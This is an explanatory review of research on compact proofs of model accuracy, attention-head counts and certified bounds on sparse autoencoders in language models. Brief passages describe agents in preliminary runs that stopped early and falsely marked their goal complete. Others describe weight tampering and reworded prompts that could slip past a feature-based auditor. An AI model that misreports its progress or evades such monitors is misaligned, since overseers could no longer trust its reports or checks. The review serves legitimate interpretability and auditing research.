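A held-out test can bound a model's average error without any knowledge of how the model works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights to work out what algorithm it uses. They usually test their explanation by experiment, for example by removing part of the network and seeing what changes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead turned explanations into proofs that a particular network answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly. They judged an explanation by how close the proved share came to the true accuracy and by how little computation the proof took.

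### A transformer that finds the largest number

The task is to read k whole numbers and output the largest. In the main experiments k is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can test them all, so the bounds can be compared with the true accuracy. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starts, each on 384,000 random sequences. The models' average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92%.

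Each model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. It has no ReLU layer. The model gives every number in the sequence a score sᵢ, which depends on that number and on the last number in the sequence, q. It then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

Leaving out some small effects of position, the output for each candidate answer c is

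output(c) = D(q, c) + Σᵢ aᵢ T(tᵢ, c),

where the tᵢ are the input numbers and D and T are 64×64 tables computed from the weights. The model answers with the c that has the highest output.

The scores and tables show how the models find the maximum. The attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by 1, almost regardless of q, so each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.5 times as much attention as the number just below it. The table T copies numbers to the output, since in the row for a number t, the entry for the answer t is on average about 22 higher than the others. The table D contributes little.

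With the sequence (10, 50, 49, 20), for example, 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets almost all the rest. With average table entries, the attention to 50 puts the answer 50 ahead of the answer 49 by about 17, and the attention to 49 reduces this lead by about 5, so the model answers 50. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

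### What was proved on paper and what ran as code

Each proof consists of a program that takes any set of weights for this architecture and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy of the model with those weights. TorchLean similarly combines a checker with a theorem about the checker.

No proof assistant checked the argument or the programs. The argument is on paper, and some of its steps are only sketched for the programs that need the least compute. The programs run in PyTorch using floating-point arithmetic, while the argument is about real numbers. Gross and colleagues describe how to close this gap by bounding the rounding errors in the program and the model and subtracting both bounds from the result, but they leave this to future work.

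Gross, a Coq developer, said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), that the argument was still on paper but that a proof assistant could check it. With AI systems to write the formal proof, this would take much less work than in 2024. Machine checking would make the guarantees more trustworthy but no tighter.

### Three kinds of proof

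The simplest program runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. Its bound is exact and requires no understanding of the model. With k = 4, it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, or about a minute of computing. With k = 20, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

A second program checks far fewer cases because the numbers in a sequence affect the output mostly through a weighted average. For the sequence (50, 10, 30, 20), the program can prove that the model gets it right by checking only simpler sequences that have the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number, such as (50, 10, 10, 20) and (50, 30, 30, 20). Roughly, a mixture of 10 and 30 cannot push the model closer to a wrong answer than the worse of the two could alone. This is difficult to prove because changing one number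 changes the attention on all the others.

The program therefore goes through triples of numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the worst about their order. For each pair of largest and last numbers, it finds which other numbers are safe and counts every sequence made from safe numbers as correct. Suppose the largest and last numbers are both 50, and two of the other three positions hold smaller numbers. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. If 48 of the 50 smaller numbers are safe, the program counts 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences as correct. The model may also be right on the other 588, but the proof does not count them.

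This program certified 95.3% accuracy with about four million times less computation than trying every input. Gross told Filan that the program needs surprisingly little insight. The explanation only has to include the fact that the model gets its answer by attending to a single number, and the proof can treat everything else as error.

The remaining programs also avoid triples. For each pair of largest and last numbers, they set a gap, typically between 1 and 5, and consider all numbers at least that far below the largest together, assuming the worst combination. They count all sequences with a closer runner-up, about 7% of the total, as wrong.

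Some of these programs also approximate the 64×64 table of attention scores by a rank-one table, whose entries are products u(q)·v(t). This replaces 4,096 numbers with 128. In the trained models u is nearly constant and v rises steadily with t, so the approximation expresses the explanation "attend to larger numbers" as a formula. The approximation fits well. When the researchers split the table into rank-one pieces, the largest was about 620 times the size of the next. The program uses the largest piece exactly and must bound the rest.

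| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Triples | 34 million | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| Pairs, exact tables | 2 million | 70.2% | 99.9% |
| Pairs, low-rank attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 99.9% |
| Pairs, low-rank scores and low-rank D | 2 million | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Same, with the cheapest error bounds | 2 million | 28.3% | 99.9% |

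In models this small, the low-rank approximations save no computation. They would help more with a larger vocabulary, but only for part of the computation, because Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to bound the copying table T.

Bounding two terms separately loses information about what they have in common, as interval bounds do. The proof behind the 70.2% in the table avoids much of this loss by moving the shared average from one term to the other before bounding them. Without this step, the same proof certified only 34.9%.

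The programs also work for longer sequences. On another 604 models, the triples proof certified 94.1% for k = 5 and 88.4% for k = 20, in under two minutes.

Testing the model on random sequences would give a better lower bound on average accuracy than the proof does. If a model got 99.92% of 10,000 random sequences right, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee an accuracy of at least about 98.4% with 99% confidence. But the proof also identifies groups of sequences that the model always gets right. It therefore gives a bound for any other mix of inputs, and an adversary would have to look for mistakes outside those groups.

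### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues combined different options for each step to produce 102 programs, and ran them on all 151 models. To estimate how much of the model each program left unexplained, they counted the numbers it has to calculate because the explanation doesn't supply them. Shorter proofs left less unexplained. Trying every input leaves 64 outputs unexplained for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The triples proof leaves about 16,000, and the proofs that need less computation leave between 4,000 and 8,000.

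This correlation is partly built in, since the measure counts what the program works through by brute force. The relation between understanding and tightness is more informative. Across all the programs, those that used more understanding gave worse bounds, because every simplification loses something. But among programs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models that the explanation fitted better. For one type, the fitted line rises by about four percentage points when the largest piece of the attention table goes from 500 to 700 times the size of the next largest, but the line accounts for only 41% of the variation between models.

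The length of an explanation does not measure how much it reveals about a model's mechanism. "It returns the maximum" would be a short and accurate description of a perfect model, but it leaves out how the model finds the maximum, so the only way to verify it is to try every input. Tests that remove the parts of a network that an explanation doesn't mention do not penalize unnecessary detail, so an "explanation" consisting of the whole network passes them perfectly.

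Gross told Filan that he wanted a measure that would hold up even if a powerful AI system were producing the explanations and trying to score well. With proofs, a wrong explanation results in a loose bound or a long computation, so a short proof with a tight bound is hard to fake. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess any explanation of a model's mechanism, whatever technique produced it. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about these particular models.

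### How small errors add up

A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but someone who knows only their sizes has to allow for a total of 1. Shorter proofs have this problem wherever they replace part of a model with an approximation.

The attention scores come from a product of four weight matrices. In their main model, Gross and colleagues removed the largest one or two rank-one pieces from each matrix and multiplied the remainders together. In the resulting table of errors, no two entries in the same row differ by more than 1.85. The attention score rises by about 7 whenever a number goes up by 1, so the error is about a quarter of that increase and hardly matters. But multiplying the matrices takes the heavy computation that a short proof is supposed to avoid, and methods that need less computation give much larger bounds on the error.

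| Method | Limit on the difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices and find the product's largest singular value (the most it can stretch any input) | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find each matrix's largest singular value and multiply these | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Take the root of the sum of squares of each matrix's entries and multiply these | 2,732 | 390 |

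An error limit of 390 steps makes the proof useless because the numbers only go up to 63. With a limit of 14 steps, the proof has to allow for the model attending to the wrong number unless all the others are at least about 14 below the largest, which is true of only about 40% of sequences. The shortest proof used this limit and certified 29% accuracy for the main model.

The limits that take little compute are so high because they assume that the direction in which one matrix's error is largest lines up with the worst direction of the next. In the trained model these directions mostly don't line up, but the researchers have no short argument for why, and they suspect that often none exists. If so, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle, because there would be nothing further to explain. More layers would make the problem worse, since the overestimates multiply.

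### Modular addition and larger models

The 2024 models lacked the ReLU layers that make up much of an ordinary transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to one such layer, in a transformer that adds two numbers between 0 and 58 and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the ReLU layer and what comes out, but had confirmed what it does only by trying every input.

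The network represents numbers as angles. Let ω be a multiple of 2π/59, so that adding 59 to a number brings its angle back to the same place. Apart from a factor that is the same for every answer, neuron i adds approximately

wᵢ · ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(ωc + 2φᵢ)

to the score of the answer c, where wᵢ and φᵢ are fixed for each neuron. The angles φᵢ are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Each neuron therefore acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum over the neurons approximates the area:

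∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One formula covers every a, b and c, so the only remaining step is to bound the difference between the rectangles and the curve. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's width limits its error. With 100 equal rectangles, for example, the total error would be at most 0.2, compared with a score of 0.67 for the correct answer.

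In this way Yip and colleagues obtained informative bounds on the layer's output without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs, and they confirmed their explanation on another 150 models. But Gross told Filan that the bounds were not very tight. Some rectangles are too high and others too low, and in the trained network these errors cancel better than the researchers can explain.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks made from cosine or square waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of neurons grows without limit. A guarantee for a trained network would also require a bound on how far it is from the ideal one, which is the difficult part. In a third project, on a generalization of addition called group operations, Gross found that nearly all the computation in the proof went into such a bound.

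These follow-ups cover more kinds of components than the 2024 paper did, but not larger models. In early 2025 Gross was advising a project that used crosscoders to study language models. A crosscoder rewrites a model's internal activations, across all its layers, as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. If the features did not affect one another, a proof could consider each feature once instead of considering every text. The project planned to measure how strongly each pair interacts. Gross expected the resulting accuracy bounds to be useless as guarantees, and wanted the measurements mainly to show where the explanation was incomplete. Researchers who do use proof assistants have since taken on narrower questions, such as what a single attention head can represent and what they can guarantee about sparse autoencoders, close relatives of crosscoders.

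Gross didn't expect compact proofs about deployed models unless developers were willing to change those models. Developers could, for instance, train a model further to suppress its unexplained noise, or have an AI system write a simpler program that works on the same principles. Where people need guarantees, he thought it made more sense to prove properties of the code an AI system writes than of the system itself. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI often recommend this too.

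### Heuristic estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the 2024 work, has been looking for an alternative to worst-case proofs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose treating quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For example, if each of two conditions holds for 10% of a model's inputs, the first estimate is that both hold for 1%. If someone then points out that the same feature triggers both, the estimate rises. The estimate is a best guess that improves with more arguments, and the true value may be higher or lower.

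Mathematicians often use heuristic arguments informally, for instance about prime numbers, but in 2022 there was no formal account of which ones are valid. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continued the search for an estimator whose output looks reasonable in light of a given set of arguments. One difficulty is cherry-picking, since someone can keep an estimate away from the truth by supplying only the arguments that raise it. A proved lower bound does not have this weakness, because it stays true regardless of which other arguments were left out.

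The leftover matrices in the attention scores show how much such an estimate might gain. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of these matrices with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31. The actual figure was 1.85, and the upper limit in the shortest proof was 97. Treating the leftovers as random noise is therefore far more accurate than assuming the worst case. But the estimate is about 30% too low, much more than chance would explain, so the leftovers are not pure noise. The researchers suggest that training tolerated larger errors for larger numbers, where the runner-up tends to be further behind.

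Gross suggested to Filan that researchers could combine the two methods, using proofs for the parts of a network that they understand and heuristic or sampling-based estimates for the rest. This seems reasonable for average accuracy, since an error of 30% in a small term would rarely matter, but it is much riskier for rare failures. Gross gave the example of a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. That proof would also rule out any attack that lets an outsider run code on the computer, because the code could print something. An estimate that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out such an attack. Someone who tampered with a model's weights could similarly make many small terms reinforce each other on one chosen input, and an estimate that treated the terms as independent would miss this unless somebody had noticed the pattern.

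## How many attention heads a computation needs

Yip and colleagues explained the ReLU layer of a transformer that does modular addition. Viswanathan and colleagues started from a puzzle about the attention heads in a network of this kind, which Neel Nanda and others had analysed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The puzzle was that a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that reveals some property, could read parity from all the heads together but hardly from any one of them. (The paper gives no figures for either result.)

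Training may have spread a computation over several attention heads when one would have been enough, or a single head may be unable to do it whatever its weights. A proof can settle whether one head is enough, and Viswanathan and colleagues gave this problem to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI.

### Why one head gives a ratio

The model's input is n bits followed by a fixed query token. The vector at each position is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. H attention heads run in parallel, and the model outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the resulting numbers at the query token exceeds a threshold. The model has only one layer and no ReLU units, but its width and precision can be arbitrarily large. The head complexity of a function f is the smallest H for which some choice of weights computes f correctly on all 2ⁿ inputs.

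Take one head. Before normalization, the attention it pays to position i depends only on the position and the bit there. Call it ρᵢ if the bit is 0 and αρᵢ if the bit is 1. The factor α is the same everywhere, because switching a bit from 0 to 1 always adds the same vector. Since xᵢ is either 0 or 1, the attention equals

ρᵢ + ρᵢ(α − 1)xᵢ.

This is an affine function, meaning a constant plus a multiple of each variable. The linear test turns what the head reads at position i into a single number, which also depends only on the bit there. Multiplying this number by the attention gives one value for 0 and another for 1, and any such quantity is affine in xᵢ. The head adds up these products over all positions, including the query token, and divides by the total attention. Its contribution to the score is therefore

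N(x)/D(x) = (b + Σᵢ Aᵢxᵢ) / (d + Σᵢ Cᵢxᵢ),

where D(x) is always positive.

Viswanathan and colleagues also proved a converse, that a head can produce any ratio of this form with a positive denominator if the Cᵢ are all positive or all negative. A wide enough model can produce H of these ratios at once by giving each head its own coordinates. Finding how many heads a function needs therefore reduces to finding how many ratios it needs, without considering the embeddings or weight matrices.

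With one head, the score is c + N(x)/D(x) for some constant c. Multiplying by D(x) does not change its sign and leaves cD(x) + N(x), which is affine. A single head can therefore compute only functions that compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, such as AND, OR and majority. Every affine function g of two bits satisfies

g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0).

Parity would require the right-hand side to be positive and the left-hand side to be zero or negative, so one head cannot compute it. Viswanathan had published this argument for two-bit parity, also called XOR, in an earlier blog post, *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR*. The argument also shows that a single head can be right on at most three of the four inputs, which it already achieves by computing OR.

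### Two heads for two bits

Let t = x₁ + x₂ be the number of ones. Two heads can produce the score

−1 − 3.75/(t + 1) + 8.75/(t + 2),

which is positive only when t is 1.

| t | First head | Second head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.75 | 4.375 | −0.375 |
| 1 | −1.875 | 2.917 | 0.042 |
| 2 | −1.25 | 2.1875 | −0.0625 |

In one construction, the first head gives the query token a weight of 0.5 before normalization, each 0 a weight of 0.25 and each 1 a weight of 1.25. The weights total t + 1, where t is the number of 1s. Only the query token has a nonzero value, −7.5, so the head outputs −7.5 × 0.5/(t + 1) = −3.75/(t + 1). Each additional 1 reduces the query token's share of the attention and moves the output closer to zero. The second head works the same way, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5 and a value of 8.75. The two outputs shrink at different rates, so their sum can rise and then fall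 as t increases, which neither can do alone.

The numbers in the score above come from a general method. The polynomial −(t − 0.5)(t − 1.5) has the right signs at 0, 1 and 2. Dividing it by (t + 1)(t + 2), which is positive at those points, keeps the signs, and splitting the result into partial fractions gives the score.

### A lower bound from polynomials

Multiplying by the denominators also works with more heads. For two heads, it turns the score into

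cD₁D₂ + N₁D₂ + N₂D₁,

a polynomial of degree at most 2 with the same sign as the score. For H heads, the degree is at most H. The threshold degree of a function is the lowest degree of any polynomial that is positive exactly where the function is 1, so a function needs at least as many heads as its threshold degree.

For symmetric functions, which depend only on the number of ones, this bound is exact. Averaging a polynomial over all reorderings of the input leaves a polynomial in t alone, with no higher degree. It must cross zero whenever the function changes value as t goes up, and a polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times. (This part was already known from work by Aspnes and others in 1994.) The partial-fraction recipe then produces the function with one head per change. For ten bits, the theorem gives these counts:

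| The function is 1 when | Heads needed |
|---|---|
| There is at least one 1 | 1 |
| There are more ones than zeros | 1 |
| There are exactly five ones | 2 |
| The number of ones is divisible by three | 7 |
| The number of ones is odd | 10 |

Other functions can need more heads than their threshold degree. Viswanathan and colleagues give an example with ten bits, written as two groups of five numbers sᵢ and tᵢ that are each +1 or −1. The function is 1 when

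(Σᵢ sᵢ)(Σᵢ tᵢ) − 3 Σᵢ sᵢtᵢ > 0.

This function has threshold degree 2 but needs at least three heads. The two-head polynomial equals (cD₁ + N₁)D₂ + N₂D₁, a sum of two products of affine functions. Each product adds at most 2 to the rank of the 5×5 table of interactions between the groups, so with two heads the table has rank at most 4. But the function's signs force the table to have rank 5.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol found the theorems

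The recorded run started on August 25, 2026. A single agent worked for 9 hours and 38 minutes without human input or web search and wrote up its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers then asked it to formalize the main results in Lean, which took another 22 minutes.

The researchers had put considerable effort into defining the problem by specifying the architecture and head complexity, giving the two-bit case as an example, and listing questions to answer. The questions included how head complexity compares with known measures, with threshold degree listed first, and what it is for families such as parity and symmetric functions. The agent therefore had hints about the main results, but not the results themselves. An earlier run had already found them, but the agent had no access to it, so the second success suggests that the first was not a fluke.

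The prompt told the agent to assume that a complete answer existed, to keep a register of different approaches and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Without such instructions, agents in preliminary runs had stopped early and marked the goal as complete. The long run had problems too:

- it spent long periods monitoring searches that had stalled;
- it repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it;
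- it proposed a new bound and later dropped it, because an existing bound was stronger.

It also tested conjectures on small cases and abandoned several plausible ones that failed. It did not find a general formula that gives the head complexity of every function.

The ten-bit example came from a separate session, which the researchers opened because no run had produced an explicit function that needs more heads than its threshold degree. The agent found a 128-bit example in under seven minutes. The researchers then asked for smaller examples with proofs that would be easy to write in Lean, until they had the ten-bit one.

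People chose which theorems to publish and reorganized the Lean code, and a Lean expert checked that the formal statements matched the claims. The researchers did not use Comparator, which they mention as a possible improvement. The proofs are short enough for a mathematician to check by hand, so Lean adds less assurance here than it would for a long argument. The run is more interesting as evidence that a small interpretability group could do this kind of work without a specialist in Boolean functions. The researchers used an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription.

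### Other results on head count

Several groups were working on the same question in 2026. In May, Daniel Hsu's *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* showed that a linear test needs a number of heads proportional to n. In August, Hsu and Xu's *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* proved the exact count for symmetric functions in a model without position embeddings. The theorem of Viswanathan and colleagues shows that position embeddings don't reduce the count. They say they found the theorem independently. Their session on the counterexample partly supports this, since it opened on July 13 with a prompt that already compared head complexity with threshold degree.

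In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in September that n-bit parity needs exactly n heads, even if each token-position pair has its own unrelated embedding. Their proof adds the polynomial's values at inputs with an even number of 1s and subtracts its values at the other inputs. With fewer than n heads, every term leaves out at least one bit, so its values at inputs that differ only in that bit cancel. The total is therefore zero, which would be impossible if the heads computed parity.

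They also proved that 2ⁿ heads are enough for any function and that almost all functions need at least 2ⁿ/n², up to a constant factor. Parity, the standard example of a difficult function, therefore needs relatively few heads. Nobody has yet identified a natural family of functions that needs exponentially many heads.

All these counts assume a linear test after the attention layer. Hsu and Xu also allow a polynomial test of degree D, and show that D times the number of heads must then be at least the threshold degree. Ordinary transformers have an MLP after the attention layer, a small network with units such as ReLU, and this changes the number of heads needed much more.

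| After the attention layer | Heads needed for the parity of n bits |
|---|---|
| Linear test | n |
| Polynomial test of degree D | n/D, rounded up |
| MLP built for one input length | One can be enough |
| The same MLP for every input length | No fixed number is enough |

An MLP can memorize any function of a fixed number of bits, as van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformer Heads Looking for Order*. To compare head counts in transformers with an MLP, researchers therefore have to ask for one network that works at every length. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer does this for parity, although two layers are enough. Flipping any of the n bits changes the parity, but for a function that a one-layer transformer computes, the average number of bits whose flip changes the answer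 can grow only slightly faster than √n.

The number of heads still matters when there is an MLP. Van Doornmalen and colleagues show this with the task of checking that no 1 comes before a 0, which two heads can do at every length but one head cannot. One of the two heads finds the last 0, the other finds the first 1, and the MLP checks that they are neighbours. They also report Steifer and Naskręcki's result that for every k from 2 upward, some problem can be solved with k heads but not with k − 1, even with an MLP.

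### Does the theorem explain the observation?

The theorem does not apply directly to the modular addition network, which reads whole numbers rather than bits, but the argument for two bits can be extended. When a head reads two numbers a and b, the score times the total attention is still the sum of a term that depends on a and a term that depends on b. If a and b are each 0 or 1, finding the parity of their sum is the two-bit problem. So no single head can give the parity of the sum exactly, and a linear probe can be right at most 75% of the time on a balanced mix of odd and even inputs.

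One head could pass on the parity of a alone perfectly if the embeddings contained it, so the theorem would not explain why a probe failed to find it. Even for the sum, the theorem allows 75% accuracy. If a probe managed only 55%, the gap between the two figures would be due to what the network learned. Accuracy figures for each head would show how much of the observation the architecture accounts for.

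A computation can also spread over several heads even when one is enough. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes a task in which a token determines whether the model must look one or three places back. A model with one head solved it perfectly. A model with two heads did too, but its three-place lookup was spread over both heads and couldn't be attributed to either one alone. Finding that several heads share a computation is therefore weak evidence that it needs several.

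### What training finds

The theorem establishes which functions some setting of the weights can compute, but training may not find that setting. The score for two bits had a margin of only 0.042. The same method for four bits has terms as large as 56 that must cancel to leave −0.0016 when two of the bits are 1. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 56 are about 0.03 apart, so rounding could easily change the answer. Other choices of weights may be less sensitive to rounding, but gradient descent also has trouble learning parity for reasons unrelated to head count.

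Even for an easy function, training may not produce the solution a theorist would construct. One head can compute majority by averaging the bits, but the forum post *What transformers learn when they solve majority* reports that training a one-head model on this task produced something quite different.

Viswanathan and colleagues did not test their theorem on trained networks. The closest experiment is in Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026), *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One*. Their model reads two items, then a 1 or a 2, then a fixed query token, and must output the item whose position matches the number. If every pair can appear in either order, this task is equivalent to two-bit parity, because the answer is item A exactly when A's position matches the number. One head can therefore be right at most 75% of the time.

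In training, models with two heads reached 100%. The best models with one head reached between 64.6% and 72.4%, depending on the number of items, and extra width did not bring them close to 75%. Head count clearly mattered for what these models learned, but the theoretical limit did not precisely predict the one-head models' performance.

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, studied approximate answers in models with an MLP. They trained one-layer transformers to add up four different maxima over a sequence. With fewer than four heads, the error grew as the sequences got longer. With four, it fell to about one part in a million. They saw similar changes near 12 heads in a two-layer model for text retrieval and near 10 in a four-layer model for classifying images. These two results are weaker evidence because nobody knows independently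 how many features either task requires. For deeper models, Yu and colleagues conjecture that the relevant quantity is the number of layers times the number of heads.

Extra heads can also help a model train, even when it doesn't need them to represent the computation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that adding heads improved training on two synthetic tasks, and suggests that each head gives the model a separate chance to learn the right attention pattern. If so, a model with ten heads might do better than a model with five on a task that needs only one head.

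Researchers could test the theorem directly by training the one-layer model on symmetric functions of eight bits. Each function has only 256 possible inputs, so they could train on all of them, and generalization would not affect the result. They would vary the number of heads from 1 to 12 at the same total width, and use functions with between one and eight changes. No model with fewer heads than changes should get all 256 inputs right, so one that did would point to a mistake in the setup. The test would also show how many more heads than the minimum training needs. If that surplus stayed small, the theorem would be a useful guide to trained models of this kind. It would predict their head counts poorly if functions with six changes usually took twelve heads, although the minimum would still be correct.

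The researchers could also start some models from the partial-fraction solution with a little noise added, to separate what a model can represent from what training can find. If those models returned to the solution but models started from random weights never reached it, the obstacle would be that training failed to find the solution, not that the model couldn't represent it. Repeating the experiment with an MLP and a second layer would show how quickly the minimum number of heads stops being meaningful in more realistic networks.

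## Certified bounds on sparse autoencoders in language models

The theorems about attention heads concern what a network could compute with some choice of weights, but someone auditing a language model needs to know what it computes with the weights it has. Examining individual neurons helps little, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, more readable network to stand in for part of the model, and interpret that instead. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how closely such stand-ins match the model. They used language models with up to 2.6 billion weights, far closer in size to models in use than the transformers in the last two sections.

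### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds something to that list. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder takes the list x and computes

f = φ(W₁x + b₁) and then x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

The entries of f are the features. GPT-2's autoencoders have 24,576 of them, and the function φ (a ReLU, for example) sets most of them to 0. Training pushes x̂ toward x while keeping few features active, about 74 at a time in layer 6. Another language model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it, with labels such as "mold growth and health implications".

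A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the input of a layer's MLP and has to reproduce the MLP's output, which is harder than copying the input. Its features therefore describe a step of the computation.

An auditor might block any request that activates features about growing pathogens. If the autoencoder matches the model poorly on some request, the feature labels don't describe what the model is doing, and the auditor may let a dangerous request through. Researchers usually check the match as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes. They substitute the autoencoder's output into the model and measure how much the model's average loss on ordinary text changes. That change can be small even when the errors on a few inputs are large, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

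### Rewording a sentence

Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a target word with many meanings in each, and reworded the text before it at three levels:

- minor: a synonym replaces one content word;
- medium: synonyms replace all the content words before the target;
- major: a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the target word.

They then compared the 20 strongest features at the target word with those for the original sentence. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers for four of the five models, leaving out Gemma 3 1B.

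| Model | Stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap after major rewording was 0.05, which means that about 2 of the 20 features remained.

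These figures come from a search over ranges of activations and do not measure the effect of actually rewording a sentence. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation at the target word across all the rewordings. These ranges form a box, which they searched for the point whose features overlapped least with the original ones. With one rewording that changes all 768 activations, the box has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two of them are known to come from a sentence.

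The paper's main example has the same problem. It uses the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", with "somebody" as a possible replacement for "someone". Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder related to biology. The search found a point in the box where all four were outside the top eight. The opening figure presents this as a synonym fooling an auditor, but the appendix gives features only for the point the search found, not for the sentence with "somebody".

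Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that real text can do this. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, they found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a prompt can manipulate the features while the model's own activations barely change. Ordinary paraphrases have some effect too. In one sentence pair from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a feature fell from 128th to 205th place. The table above does not measure how often ordinary paraphrases trigger this weakness.

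### Bounding the mismatch over a box

A box is more useful for a proof because a bound that holds throughout the box also holds for every sentence used to build it. Ladner and Althoff call a substitute δ-equivalent to the model if, at every point in the box, each of its outputs is within δ of the model's.

The verifier has to bound the difference between two calculations that start from the same activations. As with the two scores of a classifier, it gets a tighter bound by subtracting one formula from the other before computing bounds. For example, if an autoencoder returned 0.9x + 0.05 for an input x, the error would be x − (0.9x + 0.05) = 0.1x − 0.05.

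To get such a formula for a real autoencoder, the verifier replaces each ReLU with a straight line plus an interval for the error. It can then multiply the matrices on either side of the features into a single 768×768 matrix. This avoids tracking a set in 24,576 dimensions and reduces the computation for GPT-2 by a factor of about 32.

The search for the smallest provable δ usually starts at 100, halving δ after each success and doubling it after a failure or a 10-second timeout. Once it has one value that the verifier can prove and one that it cannot, it tries their geometric mean, which is 35.4 for 25 and 50. A separate attack searches the box for the point with the largest mismatch. The true worst case lies between the largest mismatch it finds and the proved bound.

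For layer 1 of GPT-2's autoencoder, the proved bound was below 1. Ladner and Althoff saw differences of about that size in the model's own activations when the input changed. The bound grew in later layers. The attacks also found larger mismatches there, so looseness in the proof does not fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff doubt that these layers still allow meaningful interpretation.

The autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B are harder to bound because each keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features, and which 32 it keeps can change within the box. For major rewording, the verifier could not classify 131,037 of the features as kept or dropped. In layer 1, the median worst mismatch lay somewhere between 0.19 and 1.94 for major rewording and between 0.06 and 0.23 for minor rewording.

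### Retraining for a smaller bound

Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder on 600 sentences, penalizing the size of the set of possible errors. On 200 other sentences, the median proved bound was about 90% smaller than before retraining. They also report that the volume of the error set shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, but this is roughly the same tenfold reduction raised to the power of 768.

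After retraining, the median bound was still about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. The median box in this layer extends only 0.69 from its centre in any one coordinate, so the median bound on the error is about 70 times larger than the change in activations it is supposed to cover. The true error may be much smaller, but an auditor could not conclude from this bound that the autoencoder tracks the model's activations when the wording changes.

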